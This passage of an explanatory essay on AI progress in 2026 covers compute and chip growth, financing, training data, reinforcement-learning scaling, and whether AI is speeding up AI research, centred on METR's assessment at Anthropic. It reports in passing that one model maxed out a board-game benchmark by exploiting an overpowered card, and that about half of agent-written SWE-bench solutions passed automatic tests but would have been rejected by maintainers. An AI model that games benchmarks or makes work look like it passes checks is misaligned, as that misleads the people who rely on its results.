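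AI's progress in mathematics does give some support to his related view that the range between ordinary and exceptional human minds is narrow compared with the range of possible minds. AI went from the standard of the best school students to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. If AI passed through the human range of research taste as quickly, an AC that started with mediocre taste could become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in about a year. Research taste may well improve more slowly, because it is much harder to check than a proof.

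Christiano's prediction that a slightly worse version comes first also held up in mathematics. AI solved Olympiad problems before open problems, and a partial Riemann result came before the full one. But continuous progress gives people time to react only if the steps are far enough apart, and the last two were six weeks apart.

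## Whether compute, money and training methods can keep growing

A steady rise in the ECI requires effective compute to multiply every year. This growth can continue only while companies can get and pay for enough chips, and find data and training methods that use them well. People who forecast a plateau usually expect one of these inputs to run short by about 2030, so projecting the growth of each input gives a rough date for a slowdown.

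### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, doubling in under five months, because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out. The doubling time has roughly doubled since then, but AI progress still sped up in 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

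The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth over a year at 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for computing power. The agent figure accounts for chips' memory and the communication between chips, as well as how much arithmetic they can do.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, grows about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. The price of renting a chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that it had risen by 30% in four months. A shortage like this makes companies choose between serving customers and training new models, so it can slow progress even while chip production keeps growing.

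Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has increased its output, by taking a larger share of that output. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power annually while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% by late 2030. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, they will reach 80% in early 2029. Their computing power could then grow little faster than chip production, doubling about every nine months instead of every six.

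They could avoid this slowdown only if the whole industry sped up. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles annually, it will be $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

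If investment stopped growing, computing power would keep growing, but its growth would slow markedly over several years. After a year in which the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, 60% of the stock is new. If companies kept spending the same amount each year, and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would grow by 78% in the next year and 57% in the year after.

A smaller slowdown may come around 2027. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, whose length rose about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4), unless developers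 compensated by using more chips at once.

### Data centres and power

The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power at an AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Growth in the size of the largest single site is about to pause. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a standard unit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that no site would be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It expected two bigger sites to restore the trend around the start of 2028. The pause doesn't affect the total number of chips, and companies can link several sites to train one model. But they have done so only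 on a smaller scale so far, so a developer that needs one enormous site may have to wait.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay at each level of investment:

| Investment in computing power | What the company has to wait for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Bought chips | About 6 months |
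| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If its spending triples or quadruples annually, it will pass $300 billion a year in the first half of 2028. This comparison is rough because annual spending is not quite the same as investment. A chip factory started at the end of 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031, well after a company growing at that pace would need it. Chip production is therefore a more serious limit than buildings or power, and could cause a slowdown from about 2028.

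### Revenue, debt and share prices

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue grew faster each year, but growth showed signs of slowing during 2026. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

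The news in autumn was worse. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the company's revenue. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

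Falling share prices slow AI development only if they make it harder to pay for chips. Lenders were generous in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of it pays for chips that Anthropic will rent for five years, and the rest pays for five data centres. Broadcom and Google, which gain from the sale of these chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs carries 5.75% interest. A smaller part of the debt, which Broadcom does not back and which is repaid last, carries 8.5%.

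Epoch AI concluded in August, before share prices fell, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Anthropic's guarantors also depend partly on AI spending, so a deep slump could hurt them and Anthropic at the same time. The largest cloud companies are also less able to fund expansion themselves. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

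Some people in the industry already see capital as a tighter limit than chips. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and that meeting it could cost close to $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 156 gigawatts would cost about $5.9 trillion. AI companies could not raise either sum without much higher revenue or a lot of debt.

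A loss of investor confidence would take time to affect AI models. Anthropic's lenders planned to release the money for its chips in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, and companies are likely to finish most of the data centres already under construction. If investors started investing less in late 2026, the growth of computing power would probably slow most in 2028.

Revenue growth also has a limit. You and Bye point out that if revenue keeps tripling every year, it will match today's world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before about 2032 or AI transforms the economy by then. If models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep rising for a while as more people adopted them, so a year of strong sales is weak evidence that capability is still growing.

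### Text and training tasks

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and the supply of text is limited. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow 50% by 2030. It also estimated that images, audio and video might triple the data available for training.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029, about when funding can no longer sustain the current growth in computing power. It estimates that without a transformative commercial success by then, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining would take until about 2050. Companies can partly substitute text written by other models. For example, Nvidia trained a reasoning model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained one on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. This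 works well for passing abilities from one model to another, but that doesn't show it can replace new human text in training the most advanced models.

Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of difficult tasks with answers that a computer can check. Companies have to find, write or generate these tasks and keep them varied. Models learn less from long tasks for each unit of computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers a task that takes a model more than a million tokens and ends in either success or failure. The result gives the model at most one bit of information, so it learns less than one bit per million tokens. The problem gets worse as companies train models for projects lasting weeks or months, which matter most for the later milestones. No published figure shows how many suitable tasks remain, so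 it is unclear when a shortage might limit training.

### Did reinforcement learning give a temporary boost?

Some of the progress since 2024 may have come from expanding reinforcement learning from almost nothing, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued in May 2025. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, which came out four months earlier. At that rate, reinforcement learning would soon need as much computation as the largest training runs used in total. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too.

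When reinforcement learning compute catches up with total training compute depends on how far behind it started. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as capable as o1, used around 6 × 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning. The largest training runs used more than 10^26, a gap of about 170-fold. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months while total training compute grows fourfold a year, the gap closes in about 11 months. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so the two would meet around the end of that year. Epoch AI also expected them to converge by 2026.

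*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, gives a reason to expect a sharp slowdown. Using benchmark data from OpenAI, Ord found that a model typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would by using 100 times as much computation to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Spending 10,000 times that would cost $10 billion. Ord therefore expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

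Capability growth did not slow on that schedule. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI rose at 15 points a year, slightly above the average since the first reasoning models. METR's time horizon more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, doubling at least once every four months. The ECI record then did not change over the summer, but by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The main evidence of a slowdown is Naam's comparison, which covers only four months of work inside OpenAI.

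These results count against a slowdown within a year. They are a weaker test of the argument about computation, because companies don't publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning, and its share may still be small. Epoch AI also acknowledged that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the gains. Developers can also make models larger, though Anthropic cannot often repeat the size increase it made with Mythos Preview, which Todd notes cost about five times as much to use as earlier models.

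*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gave two years for a slowdown, and people who expect one can still point to the later year, 2027. But if reinforcement learning already uses a large share of compute and progress has continued anyway, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the faster trend.

### Learning from practice

Progress might also stop because AI lacks some ability that more computing power does not provide. Learning on the job is a common candidate. In July 2026, Epoch AI tested this ability with EBR-bench, in which an AI plays *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game too obscure for models to have seen much of it in training. The AI gets the rulebook and a place to keep notes. It plays 10 or 30 games, and only the last fifth count towards its score, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

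Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 games of the same board game, far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 objectives. Players lose cards to "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when the cards run out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round this way, the two stronger models lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to the models' scores.

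The result was out of date by autumn. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. To measure learning directly, Epoch AI compared each model's score after ten games with its score when it had only two. In July, the difference was zero or negative. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit found that the test might understate what models could learn with a better note-taking system.

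Even the July results suggest that such a gap need not stop progress. Newer models played better than older ones from their first game, so their developers had improved them without giving them the ability to learn from practice. A company can keep doing this by training each new model on more tasks. But the gap limits what people can do with a model after its release. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, were far slower than people who knew it, and an AI that cannot learn would keep that disadvantage however long it worked on a project.

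A lasting inability to learn would be more serious for the later tiers of a milestone model. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to learn from its own new experiments, whose results are not in any training set. If models could not do this, their time horizons on self-contained tasks could keep rising without their ever reaching that tier. But models went from no measurable learning to some in about three months, so the inability looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier.

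### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

In Kwa's model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with software efficiency growing fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. If effective compute grows at that rate and METR's time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, each doubling requires about a 2.5-fold increase in effective compute.

If the growth rate of computing power halves in December 2026, computing power will then take two years to grow 2.6-fold, which is 1.6-fold a year (the square root of 2.6). If software progress continues unchanged, effective compute will grow 5 × 1.6 = 8-fold a year and the horizon will double every 5.3 months. The growth rate of effective compute will have fallen by only about a fifth, because most of the growth came from software.

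Software progress might slow as well, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* by having investment in computing power drive algorithmic progress. If the rate of software progress halves too, effective compute grows only 3.6-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 8.6 months.

The next table starts from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon in April 2026. It gives the dates when AI would reach horizons of one working year and of 125 working years, the length Lifland once thought an Automated Coder needed.

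| What happens from December 2026 | Growth of effective compute | One working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13-fold a year | October 2028 | April 2031 |
| Growth of computing power halves | 8-fold a year | March 2029 | April 2032 |
| Growth of computing power and software halves | 3.6-fold a year | August 2030 | August 2035 |

If the slowdown doesn't affect software progress, it delays the nearer date by five months and the later one by a year. If software progress slows equally, the delays are almost two years and more than four years, respectively. A chip shortage that began in 2029 would come too late to affect the first two forecasts of year-long tasks, since AI would reach such tasks by March of that year, but it could still delay an Automated Coder considerably.

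## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

How much a chip shortage would delay advanced AI depends on how fast software improves in the meantime. If AI speeds up software research, progress could continue at the same pace, or even accelerate, with fewer new chips. Milestone forecasters have long expected AI to speed up software research, but until autumn 2026 outsiders had little direct evidence that it was doing so.

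### The feedback loop

A better AI does more useful research, the research makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces a better AI. In the AI Futures Model's central equation, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against this loop:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that whenever S doubles, the better AI multiplies research effort by m. The top of the fraction is then m times as large and the bottom is 2^β times as large, so growth speeds up if

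m > 2^β

If β is 0.5, m has to exceed 1.41 for growth to accelerate. If AI doubles research effort each time S doubles (m = 2), growth becomes 1.41 times as fast with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first took a year, S would pass every finite level within about 41 months. If m is only 1.2, each doubling takes 18% longer than the last, and growth slows.

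The condition assumes that the company adds no chips or staff. Real companies add both, so progress can accelerate for a time even when m is too small. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call acceleration that doesn't depend on these additions self-sustaining, and they roughly estimate whether it had begun.

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing β times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues took both to have tripled each year, which makes β about 1, so research effort has to double with every doubling of software efficiency. They converted software gains into capability using Epoch AI's data, in which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Their threshold is therefore a rise in research effort of roughly 15% per point, which doubles it over 4.5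 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The recent average seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x. A rise from 1x to 4x over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human labour, which is one part of research effort.

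But they also think the gain per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate how strong the feedback loop is now.

### How scarce chips can stop the loop

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that combines labour with the chips needed for experiments:

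research effort = labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only 1.46. If β is 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, labour must grow 3.5-fold with each doubling of software efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same pace.

The formula is also fairly optimistic, because it puts no limit on what extra labour can achieve. If every experiment needs a certain amount of both, a better description might be

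research effort = 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power)

With computing power fixed at 1, the two formulas give very different results:

| Labour | Research effort, Greenblatt's formula | Research effort, both inputs essential |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 2.0x |

In the last column, research effort can at most double. Each further improvement in AI adds less, m falls towards 1, and the loop fades even if ideas get harder to find only slowly. Nobody has established which formula is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues mention one inconclusive attempt, based on changes in the relative prices of labour and chips.

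Better software can relieve part of the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more of both. Such improvements also help with a second obstacle, the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. If a new method halves the computation a training run needs, the run can finish in half the time.

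Some training methods work well only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, a company with fixed computing power for training would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms, because it could not train models large enough to benefit from them.

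AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If the low-level programs that run on chips already reach half of the chips' maximum speed, perfecting them can at most double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve hold it back.

In a slower feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is already operating inside AI companies and could end the shortage of chips for experiments, but new chip factories take years to build.

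### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

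Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

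METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already includes the first reasoning models.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index | 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
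| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

A rate 1.9 times the earlier one would mean that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the statistical error of one method, and the second row shows that the choice of method matters more than that error. If the rate were 1.1 times the earlier one, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

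The 1.4x figure is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A company catching up with its rivals could also double its own pace without doubling the pace of the leading models. That explanation would fit Epoch AI's public index, where growth barely sped up between August 2025 and June 2026.

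Unreleased models account for part of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

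METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

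The redactions matter most for the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. That figure is the judgement of a few well-informed people, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Readers can still compare the 1.9x figure with public benchmark results.

Anthropic's estimates had been moving in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

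### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra works out in four steps how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

| Assumption | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Overall progress has doubled, mainly because of AI | Effective compute grows at twice its earlier rate |
| Computing power for training grows no faster than before | Software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast; Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty |
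| Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour has sped up | Labour must speed up by the square of that, 4 to 9 times |
| Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner | Labour must by now be about 10 times as fast |

For the second step, the growth rates in Kwa's model imply that software supplies about 63% of progress on a logarithmic scale. To provide all of the extra progress, software would have to improve 2.6 times as fast.

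If labour and computing power are equally important, as in the third step, research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. Making research 2.5 times as productive with the same chips then takes 2.5², or about 6, times the labour. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour lowers this only slightly, to 5.3 times.

The fourth step is the least certain. If software improves 2.5 times as fast as usual for four months, it ends up about 2.2 times as efficient as it would have been at the usual pace. If β is 0.5, keeping up the faster pace then takes 1.5 times the research effort, or 2.2 times the labour, and the required speed-up rises from 6x to 14x. If β is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it rises to about 31x. Cotra's 10x is therefore a reasonable guess within a wide range, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

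A labour speed-up of 10x is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. The 10x figure is close to the speed-up of about 12x that Anthropic's staff have informally reported from internal models. Their reports support her calculation only if they can judge their own speed-up, and past studies give reasons to doubt that.

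Tadepalli's late-November reply challenges the assumption that only labour has sped up. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments both rise 2.5-fold above their earlier trends, research effort also rises 2.5-fold, and the required labour uplift is only 2.5x instead of 5.3x. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

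METR's finding about training computation does not settle this, because companies use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. AI may still be the reason the extra experiments are worth paying for. But if the acceleration depends on a growing supply of chips for experiments, a chip shortage could end it, whereas an acceleration from labour alone might continue.

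### Rerunning the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's findings within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or about 80% of METR's acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

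Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its ranges of values, but discarded every simulation in which AI's effect in November did not match METR's estimate of 1.7x. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. They then also required a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026. This moved the date later because it excluded the many runs that were below 1.2x in May and grew faster to reach 1.7x in November.

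They compared the result with several simpler forecasts:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
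| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on when the speed-up began |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

The dates span about a year and a half. The first three methods do not include any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The self-reports could be too high, which would make the second method's date too early. All the methods depend heavily on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would shift several of the dates in the same direction. Based on this and other evidence, all the forecasters now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027.

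When fewer than one run in 25 matches the observation, filtering leaves only runs with unusual combinations of values. These runs give a sensible forecast if one of those combinations is right. But the observation may be so surprising because the model's equations are wrong, and filtering cannot correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but could not reach a strong conclusion. They also filtered on a central estimate of 1.7x, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.2x would have been much less remarkable.

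In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

He thinks METR's findings show that the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that a fixed growth rate of chips would cancel out almost any increase in labour, since the pace of progress has already roughly doubled. However, the two formulas in the table above give fairly similar results at a labour uplift of 2x and very different ones at 10x, so a limit on experiments could still take effect later. Davidson considers this the most plausible version of the bottleneck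 argument. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an accelerating loop.

If research effort did not rise much during the recent speed-up, the same effort must have produced more progress than before. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up would therefore have to accept a stronger link from effort to capability, even though their doubt weakens the link from AI to effort in the same loop.

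The self-reports can also be compared with the 15% threshold from Cunningham and colleagues. Reported uplift rose from 4x in April to about 12x in the autumn. If Anthropic's best models gained 8 ECI points in that time, in line with the industry's usual pace, each point added about 14% to the reported uplift, just below the threshold. If they gained 16 points because the pace of progress had doubled, each point added only 7%. Both figures count labour alone, so the gain in research effort was smaller. The self-reports therefore don't show that the loop can sustain itself, even if they are accurate.

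### Self-reported and measured uplift

People who use AI at work report much larger gains than controlled studies have found.

| Whose work | When | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced open-source developers, measured by METR | February to June 2025 | About 20% slower with AI |
| Developers in METR's follow-up study | From August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.2x, probably too low |
| Technical workers in a METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4x to 2x, self-reported |
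| Anthropic's staff | April 2026 | 4x, self-reported |
| Anthropic's staff, using internal models | Autumn 2026 | About 12x, self-reported |

In METR's first study, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about the same amount. The result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it still shows that self-reported speedups can be wrong.

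In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe problems with the follow-up besides AI users' reluctance to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so their recorded hours no longer showed how long each task took. It becomes harder to measure how fast developers would be without AI as they rely on it more.

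The evidence is therefore weak on both sides, because the controlled studies probably understate the uplift and the surveys probably overstate it. METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's objections apply equally to surveys that suggest a large uplift.

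Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what a 4x productivity uplift means. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely for the models of April 2026. An employee might report 4x because AI makes particular tasks four times as fast, which is a much weaker claim.

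A calculation from the 1.7x model supports the same conclusion. Given the growth rates and exponent from Cotra's steps above, the 1.2x acceleration that Lifland and colleagues assumed for May requires a labour uplift of about 1.7x, less than half the uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported in April.

### When other work is the bottleneck

Companies can count code more easily than they can measure productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

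Kwa estimated the true gain in a July post in METR's *Notes*. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that the other half of their work had not sped up, and that the two kinds of work matter equally. Under these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other work, because researchers shift their time towards whichever kind of work is slowing them down.

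If each experiment needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, researchers who stopped spending any time on coding could at most double their experiments, and would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is of little use.

The second explanation is probably partly true. In METR's 2025 study, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to 2.1x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as much code for the same purpose and that half of the code might have very little value. This would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6x.

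Computing power for experiments had not necessarily grown any faster, so the effect on overall progress would be even smaller. With Greenblatt's exponent and Kwa's growth rates, a labour uplift of 2.8x makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and 1.6x makes it 1.2 times as fast. The amount of code therefore supports a moderate acceleration in the spring of 2026, well below a doubling. It doesn't show how much AI was helping with work other than coding, or whether that help grew enough to reach METR's figure by October.

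AI shows signs of progress beyond coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI's use of computing power also suggests that its researchers find AI increasingly valuable. In July, the company said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. However, a company's use of AI can grow much faster than its output.

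### Benchmarks and broader ability

METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, and good results on such tasks can overstate how useful an AI is. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

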